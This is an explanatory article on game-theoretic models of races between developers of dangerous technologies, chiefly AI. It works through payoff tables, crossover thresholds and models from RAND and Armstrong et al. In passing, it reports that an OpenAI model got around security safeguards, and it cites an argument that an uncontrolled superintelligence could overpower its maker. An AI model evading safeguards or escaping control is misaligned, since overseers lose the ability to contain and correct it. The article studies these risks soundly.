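# Mixing cooperation and competition in models of coordination among developers of dangerous technologies

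## Why rivals keep racing when all would gain from restraint

Some technologies benefit whoever builds them first but endanger everyone if someone builds them carelessly. A developer, meaning any firm or state that decides how fast to build such a technology, wants to get ahead in the race but also to avoid a disaster that would harm all developers, whoever caused it. Researchers study this combination with mixed-motive models, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. They use these models mainly to find out why developers so rarely slow down when all would be safer if they did, and why bans and agreements are hard to keep. Nuclear arms were the main example when the theory was young, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the main example today.

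In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, spoke together in Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but said it would take some coordination. Amodei expected human-level AI sooner than Hassabis did but said he would prefer the longer timeline. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down, Amodei answered that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling those adversaries advanced chips, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could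 work it out.

Both companies kept building. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by September the leaders of four large labs, these two men among them, had endorsed a slower pace. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. Hypocrisy may partly explain this behaviour, but sincere developers could act the same way, and a model that relies on bad faith will miss what happens when everybody is sincere.

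### Restraint as a public good

A developer that slows down so that safety work can catch up lowers the shared hazard for itself and all its rivals. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because everyone receives it, including those who did not contribute. Only the developer that slowed down bears the burden of doing so. Its rivals can free-ride, enjoying the lower hazard without slowing down themselves. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the reasoning using air pollution. If too few people pay for clean air, my payment will not make it clean, and if enough people pay, I can breathe the air without paying.

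The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if all of them would gain. Social scientists had previously assumed that they would. In a large group, he thought, members will contribute only if someone coerces them or if they get a separate reward that only contributors receive. This gap between what members want together and what each has reason to do is the collective-action problem. Olson held that it persists even when a group agrees unanimously on the goal and how to reach it. If he is right, convincing every developer that the technology is dangerous would not be enough to slow any of them down.

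According to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The name slightly overstates his claim, because he made an exception for small groups. He expected their members to contribute something, though usually less than would be best for the group, and the largest members to contribute more than their share.

The leading AI companies are a small group, and in late 2026 some of them showed restraint without a rule requiring it, roughly as Olson would have expected. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards, and that Anthropic postponed its next model until at least January. Amodei put Anthropic's delay at six weeks or more, which he called "very substantial" in a race where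 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Two delays are thin evidence for a theory, though, and a company might pause only because it fears an accident of its own.

A race is worse in one respect than the cases Olson had in mind, because a developer that slows down loses ground to its rival. A farmer who pays dues to a farm lobby loses the money, but his free-riding neighbour doesn't receive it. Anthropic described its own slowdown problem this way in June 2026, when it said that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported. A model that includes only the developers' common interests leaves out the rival's gain.

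### Conflict and common interest in the same choice

When the economist Thomas Schelling published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, much of game theory dealt with zero-sum games such as chess, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The scientific background to the 2005 economics Nobel Prize, which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann, credits him with turning attention to the mixture of conflicting and common interests in almost all real decisions involving several people. Schelling treated pure conflict as a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination but not in other wars, because two enemies nearly always have some outcome that both want to avoid. He therefore used "winning" to mean doing well by one's own values, which requires beating the adversary only if the player values that.

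Anyone building a model should know a story from Schelling's preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*. John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a British defence minister, thanked him for the book, and Schelling tried to guess which of his sophisticated ideas had impressed him. It was the most basic one, that conflict and common interest can be inseparable. Strachey had always known that enemies can have interests in common, but he had assumed that those interests could be separated from the conflict.

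Model builders can make Strachey's mistake too, for example by writing an exercise in which teams first race and then negotiate about safety. The players have reasons both to compete and to cooperate, but they never have to trade one off against the other. In a technology race, going faster raises a developer's chance of arriving first and also raises the hazard for everyone, so the model has to include both effects in the choice of speed.

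### The four payoffs and the equilibrium

The smallest model in which rivals race even though both would gain from restraint has two developers, each of which chooses once between racing and restraint. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Arriving first earns a prize worth 10. If both developers make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning the prize. If only one races, it wins for certain. Each developer that races adds 20 percentage points to the probability of a disaster, in which each developer loses 20, whether or not it wins the prize. A developer's payoff is its expected prize minus its expected loss.

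Game theorists have standard names for the four results:

| Payoff | Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected prize | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | race | restraint | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Reward | restraint | restraint | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Punishment | race | race | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Sucker's payoff | restraint | race | 0 | 4 | −4 |

If the rival shows restraint, a developer gets 6 from racing and 5 from restraint. If the rival races, the developer gets −3 from racing and −4 from restraint. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and each gets −3, although joint restraint would have given each of them 5.

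Mutual racing is the equilibrium of this game, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that John Nash proposed equilibrium as a general solution for games in 1951. Although it is an equilibrium, mutual racing is the worst result for the two developers taken together. It persists because if only one developer stops racing, that developer's payoff drops from −3 to −4. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, since either developer can raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by breaking it.

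In the same example, restraint is a public good because a developer that holds back lowers each player's expected loss by 4. But it also gives up an expected 5 of the prize to its rival, so on balance restraint leaves the developer 1 worse off and its rival 9 better off.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety, four of which concern these payoffs. Cooperation is easier when the reward is high, the temptation is only a little better than the reward, the sucker's payoff is bearable, and the punishment is severe for both. The fifth condition is trust in the rival.

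In this example, racing beats restraint by exactly 1 whether or not the rival holds back, so a developer does better by racing even if it trusts its rival completely. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each developer's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint racing. Trust would matter a great deal in a stag hunt, where each developer's best choice is to do whatever its rival does.

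Tying the two choices together would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if two parties can coordinate on whether they act together, neither can free ride unless the other is in effect an altruist. If each developer could make its restraint strictly conditional on the other's, the temptation and sucker's payoffs would no longer be possible, and the choice would be between 5 and −3. Amodei's remarks in Davos fit this closely. He was confident about a deal with Hassabis but doubtful about one with foreign rivals, and he attributed the difference to enforcement.

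### What a model with one motive leaves out

A model that keeps only one of the motives is simpler but goes wrong, as the same example shows. Removing the disaster makes the example purely competitive. It becomes purely cooperative if the disaster remains but the two developers split the prize equally, whoever arrives first.

| Payoff | Both motives | Competition only | Cooperation only |
|---|---|---|---|
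| Temptation | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Reward | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Punishment | −3 | 5 | −3 |
| Sucker's payoff | −4 | 0 | 1 |

In the competitive version, the two developers' payoffs always add up to 10. Each gets 5 if both race and 5 if both show restraint. No outcome is bad for both, so a ban has no purpose, and a player who proposes one has misunderstood the game or is trying to deceive someone. Any exercise in which the first team to finish wins has this defect, even if its briefing papers discuss catastrophe at length.

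The cooperative version fails in the opposite way. Against a restrained rival, restraint scores 5 and racing scores 1. Against a racing rival, restraint scores 1 and racing scores −3. No developer is ever tempted to race, so a ban is easy to keep and hardly needs writing down. Anyone using this model to study real agreements would have to attribute every breakdown to confusion. Confusion can lead two developers who both want a common safety standard to adopt incompatible ones. They can fix that by talking, but talking doesn't remove a temptation to race. *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, a set of university slides, quotes Schelling as writing that theory "degenerates" at both extremes.

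A model of this problem therefore needs both motives, in proportions that can be varied, because their balance determines the result. In the example, racing adds 5 to a developer's expected prize and one fifth of the disaster's harm to its expected loss, so racing is the better choice as long as a disaster's harm to each developer is below 25. If the harm is 1, the game is almost purely competitive, and each developer gets 4.6 when both race and 5 when both hold back. If the harm is 30, restraint is better whatever the rival does, even though the prize is the same. A modeller who tests only one value for the harm decides in advance whether the players will want a ban and whether they can keep it.

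The degree of rivalry should be a separate parameter in the model. Suppose the developer who arrives second still gets something worth 4, perhaps by adopting the winner's technology. Arriving first is then worth only 6 more than arriving second. Racing adds 3 to the expected prize but 4 to the expected loss, so the dilemma disappears even though the hazard is unchanged. Askell and colleagues point out that arriving first is often less valuable than people assume, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and enter a market that is better understood. They treat a race in which the leader has at least a moderate advantage as the pessimistic case, without predicting it.

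### Choosing a form to fit the purpose

A mixed-motive model can take four forms. The one above is a set of equations. In a laboratory experiment, researchers offer people similar payoffs, usually in real money, and record what they choose. In a role-playing exercise, participants negotiate as governments or companies and can try moves the designer never listed. In a simulation, software agents play the roles, and in recent work these agents are often language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

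The right form of model depends on whether its builder wants to explain, predict or teach. Schelling defended the assumption of rational players by arguing that it makes theory productive, and he thought correct play could serve as a benchmark for studying actual behaviour. He also warned that the results might be a good approximation of reality or a caricature, and that people could only judge which later. A caricature may be enough for an explanation if one can see which part of it produces the result. A prediction needs measured payoffs and players who behave like the real ones, both of which a two-by-two table with invented numbers lacks.

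*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) was written to give policymakers a simple and neutral way to compare strategies for the race to AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. It therefore models just two countries, which choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that arrives second still gets a positive payoff. The countries tend to accelerate when being first is worth more than the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

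This design is sensible for studying the pace of development, but it would be wrong for studying prohibition. The model assumes that exactly one of the countries is certain to build the technology, so no treaty within it can prevent that.

When a model is used for teaching, players must grasp the rules quickly and feel for themselves the temptation to race, while the exact numbers matter much less. Future officials who play a game in which only racing makes sense may bring that expectation to their work, a risk that the other purposes only partly share. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, in order to study a bad case, but they do not find the assumption plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

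## Setting the payoffs and finding out which game they make

The payoffs in the first section's example were invented, and racing beat restraint by only 1, so slightly different numbers would have reversed the result. A modeller studying a real race should start from assumptions about the prize and the disaster, work out the payoffs, and only then say which game the developers are playing.

### From assumptions to payoffs

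Suppose two developers each choose between racing to build a technology and pausing. Winning is worth W. The winner takes what it gains from the loser, so losing is worth −W. With probability p, the winner's technology causes a disaster, which is worth −D to each developer and leaves no prize. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0.

A developer that races against a paused rival always arrives first. It gets W with probability 1−p and −D with probability p, while the paused rival gets −W or −D with the same probabilities. If both race, each is equally likely to gain or lose W, so those payoffs cancel out on average and only the risk of disaster remains. The last two columns of the table set W at 1 and D at 9, so a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

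| Payoff | Own choice | Rival's choice | Formula | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | race | pause | (1−p)W − pD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Reward | pause | pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Punishment | race | race | −pD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Sucker's payoff | pause | race | −(1−p)W − pD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

When p is 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does. It brings 0.50 instead of 0 if the rival pauses, and −0.45 instead of −1.40 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get −0.45 each, although each would get 0 if both paused, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When p is 20%, racing against a rival that pauses brings −1, which is worse than the 0 from pausing. Racing is still better against a rival that races, because it brings −1.80 instead of −2.60. Each developer now does best by doing what the other does, so the game is a stag hunt.

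The game changes where racing alone is worth exactly as much as a joint pause, that is, where (1−p)W = pD. Solving for p gives the crossover:

p* = W / (W + D)

With W at 1 and D at 9, p* is 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W. It is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 1% if a disaster is 99 times as bad.

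Racing is always the better reply to a racing rival here because one racer already creates the full risk of disaster, so joining in adds no danger and gives an even chance of the prize. In the first section's example, each racer added 20 percentage points of risk, so joining in did add danger, and no value assigned to the disaster could have produced a stag hunt. Which game the payoffs make therefore depends on how the developers' risks combine as well as on how large they are.

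### Four games from two comparisons

To classify a game, a modeller needs to know each developer's best reply to a rival that pauses and to one that races. If racing is best in both cases, the modeller also needs to know whether the developers would rather both pause or both race.

| Game | Best reply to a pausing rival | Best reply to a racing rival | Preferred joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race | race | both pause |
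| Deadlock | race | race | both race |
| Stag hunt | pause | race | both pause |
| Harmony | pause | pause | both pause |

In a deadlock, neither developer wants a ban, even one that would certainly hold. This happens when the danger is small and a developer loses less by losing the race than it gains by winning. Suppose the loser loses nothing. Joint racing is then worth (1−p)W/2 − pD to each developer, which is positive when p is below about 5.3%. The game is a deadlock up to that point, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%. The crossover to a stag hunt stays at 10% because the loser's payoff appears in neither the temptation nor the reward.

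In harmony, the developers need no agreement. Under the assumptions above, harmony appears only when disaster is certain, and even then only as a tie, since racing against a rival who is already racing makes nothing worse. It covers a much wider range of risks if the loser's technology can also cause the disaster. If the two technologies carry independent risks of p each, harmony begins at p = W/D, or about 11%, and the stag hunt shrinks to the range between 10% and 11%.

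A modeller who looks at only part of a game can easily build a deadlock into it, so the payoffs to compare are those for the complete game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs for one round are 2.4 for temptation, 2 for punishment, 1 for reward and 0.6 for the sucker's payoff, so two players who are always unsafe earn more per round than two who are always safe. The game becomes a social dilemma only because risk builds up over the whole race, and only if the maximum risk is above about 13%.

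### How sure a developer must be that its rival will pause

In a stag hunt a developer's choice depends on what it expects of its rival. Let q be the probability that it gives to the rival pausing. Racing improves its expected prize by (1−p)W in either case, from 0 to (1−p)W against a pausing rival and from −(1−p)W to 0 against a racing one. But racing adds to the danger only if the rival would have paused, so the expected extra loss is q × pD. Pausing is the better choice if

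q > (1−p)W / (pD)

With p at 20% this is 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The required confidence falls quickly as the danger grows:

| Probability of disaster (p) | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | impossible (211%) |
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

Just above the crossover, a joint pause is an equilibrium, but hardly any developer would risk pausing. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race should pause only if p is above about 18%.

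Fear of losing matters here too, but it does not move the crossover, so a modeller who reports only the type of game would miss its effect. If the penalty for losing is 3 instead of 1, p* is still 10%, but at a 20% risk of disaster the confidence needed rises from 44% to 62%.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many opponents of an AI treaty think it is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control around superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would be extremely unstable because either side could easily break out and race ahead. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash argued in more detail, comparing superintelligence with nuclear weapons. He wrote that the threat of retaliation keeps the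 peace with nuclear weapons because a country can build them without using them. In his view, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, and a side that has paused cannot retaliate. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, answers Ash with the model set out above. Ash's 50% is correct only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. The essay treats it as fairly conservative to assume that a disaster is nine times as bad, which puts the crossover at 10%, and as plausible that it is 99 times as bad. It also disputes the nuclear comparison, arguing that building the bomb was a prisoner's dilemma but that launching it is a stag hunt if retaliation is certain and a first strike would weaken that retaliation. In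 the essay's payoffs, a country gets 0 if nobody launches and −2 if it strikes first and suffers retaliation. If the enemy is going to strike anyway, the country gets −4 if it strikes too and −5 if it doesn't.

The essay then notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible by company leaders' own estimates of the risk. This conclusion is too quick, because if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a leader who puts the risk at 10% is exactly at the crossover and would need to be certain that the other side will pause. The conclusion is much safer if a disaster is 99 times as bad, since a 10% risk then requires only 9% confidence that the other side will pause. The essay does say that verification and assurance are the hard part, and that it is calling cooperation feasible only in the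 game-theoretic sense.

The point is older than the AI debate. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms build-ups both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt in 1978, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, applied the same reasoning to AI with three small games. In her arms race, each builder loses 1 and a lone builder takes 10 from the other player, so building is always best. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so nobody has a reason to build. The third game lies between these, with a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds. A lone builder expects −1, a player who passes while the other builds expects −10, and two builders expect −6 each, so a player should do whatever the other does. If the other player passes, building is worthwhile only when the chance of doom is below 45%. This threshold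 would be 50% without the loss of 1 from building, because the gain from winning is as large as the loss from disaster.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attack the case for racing from the inside. Its advocates assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any great power's military. But then a superintelligence that escaped control could defeat its maker too, and rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Whatever raises W also raises D, which makes it hard to defend a large prize and a small disaster together. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They give each side 10 for joint cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for joint defection and 0 for cooperating alone. With these numbers a state needs to be only about 11% sure of the other. (Their printed table lists the column player's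 payoff first. Read in the usual order, it would show harmony.)

The numbers make cooperation look easy, but another of their examples shows how a state that cares only about survival can still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because 10% is less than 20%, even though it values winning only for safety. It would hold back if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too.

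The two camps disagree mainly about the inputs. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says the dilemma argument rests on a hidden assumption that losing control would do less harm than supremacy would do good. *Why AGI is not like climate change* puts more weight on belief, arguing that the game stays a prisoner's dilemma as long as both players think they can race and win. Aschenbrenner also mentioned the fear that others will act on the incentive to race, and that fear can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt as well.

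A race between developers doesn't show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and assuming that it does is the most common mistake in this debate. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The cities' hurry is not evidence that the horses contain treasure. Developers will race in a prisoner's dilemma, but they will also race in a stag hunt if each expects the other to, or in harmony if they have misjudged the danger. A modeller who assumes a prisoner's dilemma from the start rules out the cases in which assurance or better information would be enough to stop the race.

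### How large is the prize?

Readers of the August essay objected that the gain from winning might match or exceed the loss from a disaster. One wrote that doom only kills everyone, while the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own values. If the gain from winning is twice the loss from a disaster, p* rises to 67%. The same reader doubted that real decision-makers calculate this way, and probably few heads of government do.

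The reader's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The essay's author replied that government leaders mostly ignore this possibility, though the heads of AI companies might not. The reader expected leaders to start thinking about life extension and extinction at about the same time.

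Life extension can also change which game the leaders are playing, because the loser might enjoy it too. Suppose it is worth 2 to each leader, whoever wins. Winning is then worth 3 instead of 1, and losing is worth 1 instead of −1. With D still at 9, the crossover rises from 10% to 25%. If the risk is below about 18%, the game is a deadlock, in which both leaders would rather race than pause together. At a 20% risk, the game is now a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt.

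Setting the reward for a joint pause at 0 treats the pause as permanent. If the pause only delays the technology until it is safer, a leader who expects to live that long gives up much less by pausing, and the reward should be above 0. An elderly leader and a young one could then face different games with the same technology. Anyone modelling a temporary pause has to decide how much of the technology's benefit remains after the delay.

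### RAND's two-country model

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, reach a similar result with a different model. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, so a country that keeps to the baseline can still win. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. Countries at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a baseline country facing an accelerated one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c. They choose once, simultaneously, with the same information and view of the benefits and risks.

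Acceleration raises a country's chance of arriving first by 0.5−x, and arriving first is worth A−B more than arriving second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5−x)(A−B) > c

and a coordination game of the stag hunt kind if c is larger. Take A as 10, B as 4 and x as 0.2. Accelerating then gains a country 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. If c is 1, both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other. If c is 3, each should keep to the baseline as long as it is more than 60% sure that the other will. Despite their opposite titles, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and the August essay thus describe much the same structure, with a dilemma on one side of a threshold and a stag hunt on the other.

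Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again until one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI they are racing for. Call r the probability that a round passes without it. (They write p for this, which here means the probability of disaster.) In such a round each country collects a return from lesser advances. If the countries must stick to one pace throughout, joint restraint is stable when

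((1−r)/r) × [(0.5−x)(A−B) − c]

is smaller than the return from joint baseline development minus the return from accelerating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma the bracket is positive. A country would therefore have to earn more per round by going slowly alongside its rival than by speeding ahead of it, which is hard to believe if faster work also brings better products sooner.

Countries can keep an agreement more easily if they can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", under which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose the numbers above still apply, with c at 1, and each round gives a country 1 if both keep to the baseline, 0.8 if both accelerate and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. When r is 0.9, AGI is ten rounds away on average, and keeping the agreement is worth 16 while breaking it is worth about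 14, so the countries would keep it. When r is 0.5, AGI is two rounds away on average, and keeping the agreement is worth 8 while breaking it is worth 8.05, so they would break it.

Since r never changes during the game, the model cannot show an agreement failing as AGI approaches. Abraham and colleagues list a changing probability among their extensions. They also note that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both, and that real countries may differ in their payoffs, information and perception of the risks. Acceleration might even slow the faster country down, by causing small accidents and a public backlash.

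### Where the five factors enter

The five conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues list can now go into one inequality. A developer should cooperate if

q × reward + (1−q) × sucker's payoff > q × temptation + (1−q) × punishment

| Factor | Term in the inequality | Change that helps |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | q | up |
| Shared upside | reward | up |
| Low exposure | sucker's payoff | up |
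| Low advantage | temptation | down |
| Shared downside | punishment | down |

Most real measures change more than one payoff. As Askell and colleagues point out, customers who pay more for safe products raise both the reward and the sucker's payoff, while fines for neglecting safety lower both the temptation and the punishment. In the model with a 5% risk of disaster, a fine of more than 0.50 on racing turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a fine of more than 0.95 makes pausing the best choice whatever the rival does.

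If the four payoffs come from the same few assumptions, a modeller should avoid adjusting them one at a time. Raising p from 5% to 20% lowers the temptation by 1.50 and the punishment by 1.35, which both favour cooperation, but it also lowers the sucker's payoff by 1.20, which makes pausing alone worse. Relative to racing, pausing gains 1.50 if the rival pauses but only 0.15 if the rival races, because the falls in the punishment and the sucker's payoff nearly cancel.

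In chicken, each player prefers to do the opposite of the other. Trust can then even work against restraint, because a developer that trusts its rival to pause has more reason to race. Abraham and colleagues found that their model produces chicken only under assumptions they consider unrealistic for AGI, such as a slower country being more likely to win.

### Developers who differ

Everything so far has treated the two developers as identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one state lead. In its model, a state that pauses can still win, and wins safely, while a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of experts. If the two states are equal, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas give a prisoner's dilemma when the harm from losing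 control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt, and above that both pause.

A large lead can produce a different outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, and the penalty for losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. This is close to what critics of a unilateral pause fear, but a symmetric model cannot produce it.

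Developers can also differ about the danger itself, and giving both the same estimate of p is a mistake with large consequences. In the earlier model with W at 1 and D at 9, suppose one developer puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The optimist is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. The pessimist would pause if it were at least 44% sure that the optimist would too, but if it knows the optimist's estimate, it knows the optimist will race, so it races as well. By its own estimate, its expected payoff is −1.80, much worse than it would get from a joint pause.

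Averaging the two estimates hides the problem that their disagreement creates. The average is 12.5%, which makes the game a stag hunt in which each developer needs to be 78% sure that the other will cooperate, and a modeller might conclude that good inspections could sustain an agreement. Askell and colleagues describe how such a disagreement affects other companies. A company that underestimates the risk sees more to gain from defecting, and more cautious companies then have less reason to trust it and more to fear from falling behind. Both Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work.

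A better model gives each developer its own estimate of the risk, p, and a belief about the other's estimate. Two developers who both put the risk at 20% can still end up racing if each thinks it likely enough that the other is an optimist. Inspections or frank talks might stop those two from racing. They would not stop a real optimist, because it would race even if it were certain that its rival had paused. Only a penalty or new evidence about the danger would change its decision.

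## Choosing the number of developers and how their safety efforts combine

How developers' risks combine helps determine which game they are playing when there are two of them. With five or ten, it also helps determine whether adding another developer makes the race more or less dangerous, and both results appear in published models.

### Four ways to combine efforts

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everybody contributes. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out other possibilities. His example, as Arce and Sandler recount in *Transnational public goods* (2001), was a dike around a circular island, whose lowest stretch determines how safe all the islanders are. Research is at the other extreme, since the greatest single effort produces the breakthrough for everyone. Some goods also have a threshold, and efforts that fall short of it achieve nothing.

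| Rule | What sets the level of safety | A danger it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | the total of all efforts | many separate accidents, with each developer adding its own share of the risk |
| Weakest effort | the least careful developer | a system that could destroy everyone, whoever built it |
| Best effort | the largest single effort | a danger that one safety discovery, free to all, would remove |
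| Threshold | whether the total is large enough | a race that slows down only if enough of the industry joins a pause |

In the simplest case, total safety is the sum of the developers' efforts. Suppose a unit of caution lowers a developer's own payoff by 1 and raises the group's by 3, shared equally. With two developers, each gets back 1.5 from a unit it contributes, so it contributes. With five, each gets back only 0.6, so it free-rides, although each would be better off by 2 if all five contributed one unit.

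The number of developers matters here because they divide a fixed saving of 3. That is reasonable for a financial loss that the industry shares, but it fits extinction badly, since a developer's loss from extinction doesn't shrink when there are more developers. If a unit of caution is worth 1.5 to each developer regardless of how many there are, every developer contributes it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes a version with diminishing returns to effort. Identical contributors then make the same total effort whatever their number. The total that would be best for the group rises as contributors are added, so the shortfall grows, but the system becomes no less safe.

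To compare the four rules, suppose each of five developers either pays 1 for a unit of caution or pays nothing, and each gains 3 if all five pay. Under the sum rule, each unit then adds 0.6 to every developer's gain, as before. The threshold is three units.

| Rule | Value of a developer's own unit if nobody else pays | Value if all four others pay | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.6 | nobody pays |
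| Weakest effort | 0 | 3 | all pay, or nobody does |
| Best effort | 3 | 0 | exactly one pays |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | exactly three pay, or nobody does |

The sum rule produces a prisoner's dilemma. Under the weakest-effort rule, a developer that stops contributing to safety destroys the benefit for everyone, including itself, so it has no reason to free-ride. But contributing alone is wasted effort, which makes the game a stag hunt. If the developers can choose among many levels of caution, any common level can be an equilibrium, up to the point where more caution is no longer worthwhile. No developer gains by deviating from the common level, because being more cautious than the others adds no safety and being less cautious loses more than it saves.

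The best-effort rule produces a game of chicken, since each developer would rather someone else contributed but will contribute if nobody else does. A threshold combines two difficulties. A developer's unit of effort is worth 3 if exactly two others contribute and nothing otherwise, so the developers have to settle both whether to act at all and who can stay out. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies makes this harder, particularly under the weakest-effort rule, according to the experiment in *All It Takes Is One* (2021).

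Hirshleifer found that people provide more of a public good under the weakest-effort rule than under the sum rule, and that the number of contributors matters less. But the number still matters when developers are unsure whether the others will contribute. In the example, contributing is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others contribute is above one third. If the others decide independently, a developer must be 33% sure that its rival will contribute when there are two developers, 76% sure of each rival when there are five, and 89% sure when there are ten.

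Differences between developers matter even more. Varian lets the cost of effort vary between contributors. Under the sum rule, the contributor with the lowest cost makes all the effort, so newcomers can only improve safety. Newcomers can only reduce it under the weakest-effort rule, because the contributor with the highest cost sets the level for everybody. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 19% with two developers, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

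Few real dangers fit the pure rules exactly. Arce and Sandler prefer softer versions, such as a "weaker-link" good, where the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. In one of their examples, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, and the game has seven equilibria, including one in which both contribute 2. They then make lone efforts more valuable, for instance by raising the benefit of a single unit from 2 to 3. Only two equilibria remain, and in each, one country contributes a single unit and the other contributes nothing. Anyone who relies on the matching equilibria of the weakest-effort rule should therefore check whether a small change like this removes them.

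### When only the winner's precautions count

In the models discussed so far, precautions cost a developer money but don't set it back in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) introduced the model that later work most often starts from, in which precautions also reduce a developer's chance of winning. Each of n developers has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because only the first AI matters.

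Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a developer doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill counts more relative to risk-taking as μ increases, so when μ is large, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

Suppose nobody knows how capable anyone is, even themselves, and all choose the same s. One developer now considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε:

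- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ.
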